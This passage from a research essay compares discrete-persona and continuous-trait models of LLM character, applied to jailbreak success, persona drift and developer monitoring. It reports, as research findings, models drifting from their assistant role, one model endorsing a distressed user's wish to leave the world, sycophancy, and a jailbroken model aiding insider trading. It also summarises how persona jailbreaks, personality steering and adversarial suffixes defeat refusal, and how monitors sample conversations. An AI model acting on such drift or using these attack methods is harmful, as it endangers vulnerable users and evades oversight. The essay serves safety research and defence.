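Between 10 and 18 sentences, the mixture goes from almost always harmless to almost always harmful. The estimated trait rises only from 5.3 to 6.7 over the same stretch, and by then it is more than halfway to 10. But the attacker succeeds in both cases, at about the same point. So whether a model's character is discrete affects how suddenly the model fails more than whether it can fail.

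Even the difference in suddenness can disappear if we record only whether the model complies. A model that always acted on its best estimate of the trait would refuse after 13 messages and comply after 14.

The pictures also differ in how much protection training can give. In the mixture, making the harmful persona a million times rarer added 14 sentences to the attack. In the trait space, developers could narrow the starting distribution, which makes the model's character less uncertain. The number of messages an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the variance of this distribution, so reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 would raise that number from 14 to 1,350. So if character is continuous, narrowing the distribution could give much more protection than making harmful replies rarer does in a mixture. Existing training methods may or may not narrow it this way.

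The two pictures also lead to different predictions about long prompts that mix harmful and harmless examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which analyses attacks on models that take images as well as text, treats each example in the prompt as evidence for or against a harmful mode. It derives that a prompt of fixed length is more likely to succeed if a larger share of its examples are harmful. We would expect the same in a trait space, but the predictions differ as the prompt gets longer. If 60% of the examples are harmful, and each harmful example adds 1 to the log-odds of a harmful persona while each harmless one subtracts 1, the log-odds rise by 0.2 per example on average and the persona's weight approaches 100%. In a trait space where harmful examples point to a value of 10 and harmless ones to 0, the same mix moves the estimate towards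 6, however long the prompt is. Researchers could test this by lengthening a prompt while keeping the share of harmful examples the same.

### Predicting the moment of failure

If evidence accumulates in this orderly way, it should be possible to predict when a model will change sides. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* does this with a formula for the log-odds that the model adopts a given persona:

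$$\text{log-odds} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt, $b$ is the log-odds before any examples, $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the evidence from each additional example shrinks. If $\alpha$ were zero, every example would count equally, as in the 14-sentence calculation.

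The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Without steering, the square root of $N$ has to reach 6, so the crossover comes at 36 examples. If steering away from the persona contributes −2, the square root has to reach 8, which moves the crossover to 64 examples.

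Diminishing returns make a low starting weight more useful to the defender. With the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, a persona with a weight of one in a million needs about 190 examples, and one with a weight of one in a trillion needs about 760, or four times as many. When every sentence counted equally, it needed only twice as many. Wolf and colleagues show that their theorem can be adapted to evidence that weakens as the prompt gets longer, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an attack.

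The researchers tested the formula on three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used five personas that these models rarely adopt on their own. Three were the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The researchers put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt while steering the model at different strengths.

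They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula fitted a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, equally well, but that model began to match the personas after just a few examples. A more capable model may therefore be easier to sway this way, probably because it picks up the pattern faster.

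This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual and predictable cause, but weaker evidence for discrete personas. The study assumes only two concepts, the persona and its opposite, and a yes-or-no question leaves no room for a moderate answer. A continuous trait with a noisy threshold could again produce the same curve. The researchers also chose personas that they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the study probably wouldn't have included a trait that stopped halfway, as in the prompt with 60% harmful examples.

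The formula also doesn't hold under very strong steering, where the answers drifted towards 50% "yes" even after many examples of the persona. The model seemed to lose its ability to answer coherently rather than settle on one persona.

### Jailbreaks that assign a character

An attacker often doesn't need dozens of examples. *The Assistant Axis* reports tests of existing jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character willing to answer harmful questions. The researchers paired these jailbreaks with questions from 44 categories of harm, making 1,100 pairs. The three models from the map of persona space gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% when the researchers asked the questions without assigning a character.

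The instruction shifted the log-odds by between 3.7 and 7.3, depending on which rates belong to the same model. In the example of the two advisers, one reckless answer shifted the log-odds by 3.8, so a description of a character can have as much effect as one or two demonstrations of its behaviour. Both pictures allow for this, since a description can identify a persona that the model already has or specify a position in the trait space.

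Steering the models towards the Assistant gave more informative results. The rate of harmful replies fell, mostly because the models engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. In one published example, a model playing a violent environmental extremist had recommended vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to the authorities. That sounds like a milder activist, whereas a mixture of the extremist and the Assistant should produce either vandalism or the Assistant's usual reply. But a few published examples can't establish how common such intermediate characters are.

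The researchers also tested whether distance from the Assistant makes a model more dangerous. They had the models play the roles from the map and asked them an unrelated question, then a harmful one. The correlation between a model's position on the Assistant Axis in the first reply and its rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52. Models that had stayed close to the Assistant rarely gave a harmful answer, which is the reason for trying to hold activations near that end as a defence. But position on the axis explains only 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

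Leaving the Assistant persona creates an opportunity for harm, but the risk also depends on which character replaces it. To account for this, a trait space needs at least one more dimension to separate the angel from the demon, and a mixture needs at least two alternatives to the Assistant. Neither requirement is a serious problem, since the map of persona space has many dimensions.

### When a harmless personality weakens a model's defences

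The characters in those jailbreaks were chosen to be harmful, but an innocuous personality can also make a model much easier to attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack fixed and changed only the instructions that set the model's personality. They used one description for each of the "big five" traits and tested seven open models with three published attack methods. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than against the default model.

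Some personalities changed an attack's success rate by more than 50 percentage points. One attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B 2% of the time by default, but 58% of the time when the model was told to be conscientious. Another succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 54% of the time by default, but 2% with one of the personalities. These rates come from 50 harmful requests, so 2% is a single success. Without an attack, none of the personalities made any model comply with a harmful request, so an ordinary safety test would have missed these differences.

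No personality was consistently safe or dangerous across attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate by 56 percentage points and another's by four, and had no effect on the third. In a simple version of either picture, making the model more conscientious, whether by selecting a persona or increasing a trait, should make it more careful about harmful requests. The result makes more sense if the tendency to refuse is partly separate from the rest of the character, and if different attacks exploit different weaknesses in it.

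For one model and one attack, Park and colleagues rewrote each personality description ten times. The traits kept the same order of risk, with openness highest and agreeableness lowest, and the trait accounted for about 74% of the variation in the attack's success rate. The effect doesn't depend entirely on wording, but wording still matters. The original description of agreeableness lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while the ten new versions raised it to 18% on average.

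The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations, just before the model replied, whether the attack would succeed. Across the default model and the five personalities, the average position along the classifier's direction had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate. This is limited evidence, because there are only six points and the classifier had learned from the same successes and failures. When the researchers applied it to 15 ordinary role instructions, such as "philosophy tutor", the correlation was 0.61. A continuous position thus predicts how vulnerable the model is, though not perfectly, and the study doesn't show that moving the model along this direction would change whether attacks succeed.

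### The same trait by two routes

If a model had a single setting for conscientiousness, changing it with words should have the same effect as changing it by steering. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for 25 personalities in *Persona Non Grata*, using about 380 harmful requests. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies.

| Model | Personality set by instructions | Personality set by steering |
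|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

When the researchers used instructions to set a personality, the ranking of personalities by danger was broadly similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Low conscientiousness and psychopathy were among the most dangerous. In Llama, a personality high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness was one of the safest when the researchers used instructions, but the most dangerous when they used steering, with 81.8% unsafe replies.

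Steering might simply have been stronger, so the researchers matched the two methods by how strongly the personality showed in replies to harmless questions. The conscientious and agreeable personality still gave unsafe replies 3.8% of the time with instructions and 81.8% with steering. They found the same reversal in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but no clear sign of it in another, QwQ-32B.

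Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Earlier research found a direction in models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from this refusal direction, so steering towards conscientiousness also makes the model less likely to refuse. Describing a conscientious person in words doesn't have this side effect. The explanation works for single traits in Llama but less well for combinations of traits and for other models.

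This limits the account in *Belief Dynamics*, in which steering and examples both change the model's belief in the same concept. That study also used Llama 3.1 8B, and its formula predicted the combined effect of steering and examples very well, but it only measured whether the model gave the persona's answers. If steering had just raised the prior probability of a conscientious persona, the model should also have taken on that persona's caution. Instead, steering seems to have changed the intended trait and the tendency to refuse in opposite ways. This is much easier to explain if the model has a trait space with several directions than if steering selects a complete persona.

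*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) presents similar evidence from language models that don't use the transformer architecture, which most chat models use. Role-play jailbreaks added a persona direction to the activations that was distinct from the refusal direction and pointed partly the opposite way (a cosine similarity of −0.30). Removing the persona direction alone left the attack's success rate at 79.5%, and strengthening refusal alone left it at 38.0%. Doing both lowered it to 17.5%. If refusal were simply part of the Assistant persona, removing the role-play persona should have restored it. In the transformers that the researchers tested, however, the two directions pointed partly the same way, so this result may not carry over to ordinary chat models.

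### Can training a personality prevent jailbreaks?

Personality training might also make models more robust. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained models on just 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The models learned to disagree with each statement even while an algorithm altered their activations to push them towards agreeing. None of the statements mentioned dangerous requests or jailbreaks.

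In Qwen3-8B, the training cut the success rates of direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods to zero or nearly zero, while scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The usual form of this training used 4,947 harmful requests. The model became somewhat more reluctant in general, refusing 66% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 53% before the training, but a model trained in the usual way refused 99%. The method also worked on Llama 3 8B and reduced the success rate of attacks on Mistral 7B by 82% on average.

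A model that firmly refuses to insult people also refuses to help with crimes, although nobody trained it to. At first sight, this looks like strong support for treating character as the source of safety. Either picture could explain it. The model could have selected a decent character from a mixture of personas, or moved towards agreeableness and conscientiousness in a trait space.

The control experiments complicate both explanations. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones, which should have produced an unpleasant character. They also tried random answers and statements about unrelated traits, such as artistic interests. All of these controls could eventually make direct harmful requests succeed less often, but they greatly reduced the models' general abilities. Training on the right personality therefore helped keep the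 model useful, but the fall in harmful replies doesn't by itself show that the model had acquired a better character. Part of the benefit may come from learning to resist disturbances to its activations, regardless of the training content.

That would fit the earlier calculation, in which making a model more certain of its position protected it far better than making a harmful persona rarer. But the researchers didn't measure how firmly the models held any trait, and they didn't design an attack against the personality training itself. The three models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

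### Strings that mean nothing

Some jailbreaks don't involve a character. Researchers have used automated searches to find strings of apparently random words and punctuation that make a model comply with a harmful request. These strings don't seem to contain any information about personality.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these strings are in tension with the persona selection model, because they doubt that gibberish in a request leads a model to predict a more compliant Assistant. They suggest that the string instead exploits a bug in the language model and corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk could change how a character in a story behaves. Personas may still matter after that, because once the bug has made the Assistant begin a compliant reply, the model will infer that the Assistant is complying and continue accordingly.

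*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports the first part of this explanation. These strings act on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of the text. They dominate attention at the last few positions before the reply begins and crowd out the user's actual request. Strings that work on many different requests do this more strongly. Suppressing this effect made the attacks less successful and left the model almost as useful. The strings exploit a shallow fault in how the model processes its input, rather than gradually building up evidence about a character.

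Either picture can be stretched to cover the strings, but not in a way that would help us predict which ones work. In the discrete picture, the mixture formula assigns a weight to each persona after any text, so we could say that gibberish must be more probable under the harmful persona. But every persona is extremely unlikely to write such a string, and nothing in the training data determines which is most likely to. In the continuous picture, we could say that the string moves the model's activations to a harmful position, but that is true of any successful attack.

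These attacks also limit what developers could gain from settling the debate about personas. Even if developers removed every harmful persona from a mixture, or fixed every trait at a safe value for ordinary text, a string could still interfere with the computation that turns the Assistant's character into a reply. Merzouk and colleagues' training did protect Qwen3-8B against two methods that search for such strings, even though they ran the searches directly on the trained model. The strings carry no message about character, so the training probably worked by making the model's activations harder to disturb.

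## Does the Assistant persona slide or switch in long conversations?

A chat model can leave the Assistant persona during a conversation even when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. If the model has distinct personas, this persona drift should be a switch, with the Assistant replying up to some turn and another persona replying after that. If its character is a position in a trait space, the model should instead slide away from the Assistant through every degree in between.

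### What stability means

For a mixture of two personas, stability depends on the chance $a$ that the model switches away from the Assistant on a given turn and the chance $b$ that it switches back. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model is out of character on turn $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = a + (1-a-b)\,p_t$$

With $a$ at 2% and $b$ at 18%, the model is out of character 10% of the time in the long run, and episodes last five or six turns on average.

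In a trait space, stability depends on how hard the conversation pushes the model and how strongly something pulls it back. Let $z_t$ be the distance from the default position, $u$ the push on each turn, and $k$ the share of the distance that the model recovers each turn:

$$z_{t+1} = u + (1-k)\,z_t$$

If $u$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.2, the distance levels off at 5, where the pull cancels the push. The model covers about half of that distance in three turns. Without the pull, it would keep drifting for as long as the push lasted.

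The two equations have the same form, so a hundred conversations that each switch abruptly, at different turns, can have the same smooth average curve as a hundred that slide gradually. In both equations, the factor in front of the last term (0.8 in these examples) is the carryover, the share of a displacement that remains one turn later.

### Drift in four kinds of conversation

*The Assistant Axis* reports an experiment on drift in everyday conversations. The researchers had another AI model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, the nature of AI, and emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist. They wrote five user characters for each subject and 20 topics for each character, which gave 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each. They ran these with the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models used to map persona space, with three different models as the user,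 and measured where the replies lay along the Assistant Axis.

In coding and writing conversations, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI, they moved much further away. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. But the published curves average activations over all conversations on a subject, so they would look smooth even if the model had switched abruptly in each one.

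Individual conversations are more informative. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. Llama first described its goal as providing assistance, later claimed a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Its position on the axis fell slowly throughout. In another, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was conscious and ended up calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Both look like slides, but the users were escalating too, so the models may only have matched each new message. The researchers also picked these conversations as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

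### What the latest message predicts

The researchers also looked for what moves a model along the axis. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict the position of the reply that followed. The embeddings explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

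Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models close to the Assistant persona. Users moved them away from it by demanding that they reflect on their own nature, asking for writing in a particular voice, or disclosing emotional pain.

It may seem odd that a message predicts where the model is but not how it got there. Yet a model with no carryover at all would produce this pattern. Suppose its position depends only on the latest message, plus random noise. The change from the previous reply then also depends on the previous message, which the regression leaves out. If the effects of successive messages have a correlation of $\rho$, the latest message explains this share of the change:

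$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{(1-\rho)^2\,R^2_{\text{position}}}{2\,(1-\rho R^2_{\text{position}})}$$

If the messages are unrelated, the figure is half the share of the position that a message explains, or 0.27 to 0.39. If they have a correlation of around 0.5 to 0.6, which is plausible within one conversation, the figure is about 0.10, as in the experiment.

Momentum should produce the opposite pattern. If each message pushed the model and the pushes added up, the latest message would predict the change in position better than it predicted the position itself, because the position would also depend on all the earlier pushes.

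Sticky switching, in which a model rarely changes persona but keeps each new one for many turns, is harder to rule out because the user reacts to the model. On most turns, such a model's position would change only by noise, which no message can predict. The user's message would still predict the position itself, because people talk differently to a mystic than to an assistant. A complaint that the model is "still hedging", for example, reveals how it replied last time. The regression is therefore evidence against simple momentum, but it is consistent with both a model that responds afresh to each message and one that switches and sticks. Researchers could distinguish between these two by sending the same message after different, randomly chosen histories.

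### How much carries over

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They tracked whether three open models refused requests, agreed with users too readily or gave false answers in 20-turn conversations. For each behaviour, they added the chance that a model showing it would show it again on the next turn to the chance that a model not showing it would still not show it on the next turn. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference, and any excess over 1 is the carryover from the equations above. The carryover averaged 0.31, with nearly 0.6 for refusals and a little over 0.1 for false answers.

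The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other. When they shuffled the questions, average carryover fell to 0.06. They conclude that a coherent topic sustains the effect. But similar questions also call for similar replies, so a model with no carryover would still refuse five requests in a row if all five were about weapons.

A better-controlled test on Llama 3.1 8B compared replies to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The carryover was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the dataset. Earlier behaviour seems to affect later replies, but even with a carryover of 0.20, less than 1% of a displacement remains after three turns. If the models had been switching between lasting personas, one more inclined to refuse than another, the tendency to refuse should have survived a change of topic much better. However, the conversations were mostly trivia questions and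 isolated requests, and nothing in them would have drawn a model far from the Assistant.

When a model's behaviour flipped from one reply to the next, its activations rotated by an average of 77% of the angle between the two typical states. A model's behaviour can therefore switch while its activations move only part of the way.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tried to measure the pull. They had models repeatedly rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a chattier style. On each turn, they measured how far a model's word predictions diverged from GPT-4.1's, then plotted the change in this divergence against its current value. In the trait-space equation, the slope of this plot is $-k$, so a gentle pull gives a slope slightly below zero.

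The slopes were −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. A slope of −1 could mean that the model returns all the way to its resting level in one turn, but it would also appear if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, with no displacement to recover from. Reminders of the original instructions lowered the estimated resting level of divergence from 20.4 to 17.6 in the 8B model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 in the 70B model.

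*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) instructed three models to be cold or sarcastic and followed them for 100 turns. The cold personas became warmer and more humanlike in all three models, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models. Since these models are warm and polite by default, this looks like a slower return towards the Assistant. But a gradual slide and more frequent switches could again produce the same averages.

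### Attractors in a continuous space

An attractor is the state a system settles into from anywhere in the surrounding basin. In 2025, Anthropic reported a possible attractor in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

It's tempting to treat each attractor as a discrete persona, but continuous spaces have attractors too. The trait-space equation above has one, at a distance of $u/k$. A space can also have two. Suppose a trait changes over time according to

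$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3 + h$$

where $h$ is the push from the conversation. Without a push, the trait settles at −1, which we can call the Assistant, or at 1, which is some other character. A steady push of 0.3 moves the Assistant only from −1 to −0.79, and it returns when the push stops. A push of 0.4 carries it all the way across, and it then stays near 1 even after the push has ended. The model passes through every intermediate position but doesn't stop at any of them, so an observer would probably report two personas and a switch.

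Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Each model debated either a copy of itself or a different model. Ko and Geiping embedded each reply and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected how a model argued more than the subject of the debate.

When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started in similar places but moved to different regions depending on the model. Some of the debates were repeated with new random seeds, and they moved to similar regions again. The pattern was also similar when the models discussed topics neutrally instead of arguing opposing sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself most often, for example, while some other models were more prone to flattery.

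The paper's separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies. All the models scored above 1 (1.50 to 4.08), but the score can never fall below 1, because the distance between two sets of replies includes the spread within each set. Two models with equal spread and completely overlapping regions would score 2.

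When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Models also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by roughly 70 to 90% of the distance between them, so they weren't simply blending two styles.

Partial movement fits a continuous space, since a strict switch would leave a model either in its own region or in its partner's. But these percentages are averages too, so 27% could mean that Haiku fully adopted its partner's style in about a quarter of the debates. Ko and Geiping found where conversations tend to end, but they did not push a model out of its region to see whether it would return, as it should if the region is an attractor.

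### Long coding sessions

Fifteen or twenty turns is short compared with a coding session, where a model may work for hours, editing files and running programs. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions from volunteers for *CONTEXTECHO*. To test for drift, they copied a session up to some point and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the rest of the session.

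A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant). The researchers compared scores after a real session with scores after meaningless filler text of the same length. The difference, called the drift gap, is positive if the real session made the model less like the Assistant than the filler did. In a typical case of drift, a model said Python was its favourite language instead of explaining that it had no preferences.

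The study tested 23 models from 10 organisations on one session with 9,643 agent steps (single actions such as running a command). The average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 among the 22 models tested at all 12 chosen points, and 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap. A later extension tested newer models on several sessions and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6.

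For four Claude models, the researchers also measured when the drift began. The table shows the gap after different numbers of steps.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

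Opus 4.1 didn't drift. Sonnet 4.5 drifted immediately, Haiku 4.5 within five steps and Sonnet 4.6 within 25, and the gaps changed little after that. Across all 57 sessions, the gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first.

This rules out a slow, steady slide over thousands of steps, but it doesn't rule out a trait space. If a model moved 20% of the remaining distance toward its new resting point at each step, it would cover 90% of the distance in about ten steps and then stay near that point. An early switch between discrete personas would look the same on average.

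When a session becomes too long for the model to process, the software replaces the older part with a summary in a process called compaction. If drift came from the accumulated conversation, we might expect compaction to reduce it. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible. This doesn't prove that the model is stuck in another persona, because a summary preserves much of the content and the new part of the session can move the model again within a few steps.

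Other comparisons suggest that the specific conversation history hardly matters. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, shifted the model about as much as the original text did. Ding and colleagues conclude that real coding sessions in general have this effect.

It's also uncertain how much of the effect is a change of persona. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a session that Claude had written, so the others may have been picking up Claude's style rather than drifting on their own. The models' answers to direct questions about who they were hardly changed. The measured drift also depends on which model judges it. For Sonnet 5, the average gap over all sessions ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judges. Steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis moved its activations towards the Assistant but didn't make its answers more Assistant-like,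 so position on the axis and the judge's score seem to measure partly different things.

### Removing the cause

To test whether something pulls a model back to the Assistant persona, researchers have to remove whatever moved the model away and then observe it without pushing it back themselves. Most reported recoveries don't meet this condition.

In one conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, a jailbreak had turned Qwen into an information broker who helped with insider trading. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's range. When the user later asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. The researchers see this as evidence of an Assistant attractor. But practical questions push models towards the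 Assistant anyway, so Qwen would also have returned if its persona had no attractor and simply stayed where it was until a message moved it.

Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder into coding sessions, which raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect was still there around 100 messages later. The reminder states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which practically answers the question about a favourite language. Even unrelated exchanges of the same form, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to about 2.

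*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated status checks, the agent stopped answering as Paul and referred to Paul as somebody else. The software supplied the instructions describing Paul only when a session began and left them out whenever it resumed the session, although the earlier conversation was still there. Because of this fault, Fraile Navarro could cleanly remove and restore a cause of the agent's persona.

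The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the instructions and in none of 20 sessions with them. The number of status checks hardly mattered. One check was enough to cause a failure in all ten sessions, and 15 checks had no greater effect. Fraile Navarro restored the instructions in ten sessions, and Paul came back in all of them. This looks like a switch between two identities, and the model tends to return to Claude, its default.

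The agent's identity was also less clear than its behaviour. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, it began to respond normally again after the user objected. In a larger set of recovered sessions, Fraile Navarro asked the agent who the user was talking to. Only one of 18 agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group. Most simply called themselves Claude, but four gave mixed answers, for example that they were Claude and that "Paul" was the bot's name. Asking about identity tends to produce an either-or answer, so it could make a gradual change look like a switch.

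The most useful comparison for testing attractors is between agents with different histories. When the instructions disappeared after a friendly conversation between Paul and the user, none of 20 agents visibly stopped being Paul. When they disappeared after a single automated check, all ten agents failed in some way. Two basins of attraction would produce this dependence on history, but the friendly conversation was also still in the text as evidence that the model was Paul, which could also explain the difference.

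It is difficult to bring a language model to the same context from two directions, because the model computes its state from the text. Identical texts give the same distribution of replies, and different histories leave different evidence behind. Part of that evidence is the model's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes maths problems on which models recovered from mistakes once researchers deleted those replies and kept the user's messages. In one type of failure, a detail that the model had invented early on misled it for several turns. Deleting the model's replies from a therapy-like conversation would show how much of the drift comes from the user and how much from the model imitating itself.

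A stronger test would start one conversation with messages that draw the model away from the Assistant and another with ordinary requests, then continue both with the same long series of neutral messages. If the model tends to return to a single default, the difference between the two conversations should gradually disappear. If the difference persists, the model may have settled into a second stable persona, or the different openings may still be influencing it. Testing whether equally strong messages in the opposite direction cancel the effect of the opening would distinguish these two explanations.

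## What should developers monitor under each picture?

Developers can't read every conversation, so they need to choose what to measure and how many conversations to sample. On the mixture picture, they need to estimate which persona is active and notice when it suddenly changes. They also need to sample many conversations, because a harmful persona could write every reply in a few of them and be absent from the others. On the trait-space picture, they need to track where the model is on the traits that matter, which way it is moving, and how far it is from a limit they have set.

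A steady trend in a trait gives developers advance warning. If a model's honesty falls by a tenth of a standard deviation per turn and the limit is two standard deviations away, they have about 20 turns to act. A switch between personas can also give warning if the evidence for the new persona builds up gradually. In the earlier example with steady evidence, the harmful persona's weight was 12% two pieces of evidence before it reached 50%. A monitor that estimated this weight could raise an alarm while most replies were harmless.

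### How many conversations to check

Suppose a harmful persona takes over in 0.1% of conversations, and a developer checks $n$ conversations at random. The chance of seeing the persona at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 conversations.

Now suppose the developer scores each conversation on one trait and looks only at the average. Ordinary conversations have a standard deviation of 1 on this trait, and the harmful persona lies 10 standard deviations away. Because it appears in only one conversation in a thousand, it moves the average by just 0.01. The number of conversations needed to detect a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations is

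$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size (the test's power).

| What has changed | Conversations needed to see one case | Conversations needed to detect a change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| A persona 10 standard deviations away appears in 0.1% of conversations | 3,000 | 80,000 |
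| Every conversation shifts by 0.2 standard deviations | No single case stands out | 200 |

These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that the developer knows the old average exactly. If the old average comes from a sample of the same size, both samples have to be twice as large. The figure of 3,000 also assumes a checker that never makes mistakes. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, the developer will get about 30 false alarms along with three real cases.

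The rare persona is hard to detect in the second method because of the averaging, and the trait score itself is perfectly adequate. If scores follow a bell curve, an ordinary conversation lands more than 5 standard deviations above the average about once in 3.5 million, while a persona centred at 10 nearly always does. Flagging these outliers would therefore find the persona in about 3,000 conversations, but it would miss the uniform shift of 0.2. A developer who doesn't know which picture is right can collect one set of scores and examine both the average and the extremes. (Real scores may have more outliers than a bell curve, so the cut-off should come from past data.)

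A persona that differs less on each trait is harder to find. On any one trait, about 0.13% of ordinary conversations score more than 3 standard deviations above the average, so a persona centred there would be hard to distinguish from them by that trait alone. But if it differs by 3 standard deviations on each of ten independent traits, its combined distance from the average is about 9.5 (3 × √10). Combining scores helps most when traits shift together, as the mixture picture predicts.

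Random sampling is also inefficient if the persona appears mainly in one kind of conversation. Suppose it appears in 10% of conversations on a topic that makes up 0.1% of traffic. A random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, but 29 conversations on the right topic would give the same chance. Checking 29 conversations on each of 100 topics takes only 2,900 conversations, provided the right topic is among them.

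Finding no harmful behaviour in a sample of 3,000 conversations suggests that the rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean thousands of cases a day for a service with ten million daily conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that each test query will elicit a behaviour, then extrapolating from the highest of these probabilities to deployments too large to test. This depends on the test queries resembling future ones, so the forecast could miss a persona that appears only after an unusual kind of prompt.

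### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used way to measure traits. Despite the name, each vector measures a single trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Researchers build it by the same subtraction that produces the trait vectors described earlier. They need only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

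According to Marks and colleagues, training data, instructions and examples in the conversation all move models along these vectors. Developers could therefore use one measurement to monitor both training and conversations. A rise in that measurement could have different causes, though, because the "evil" vector breaks down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

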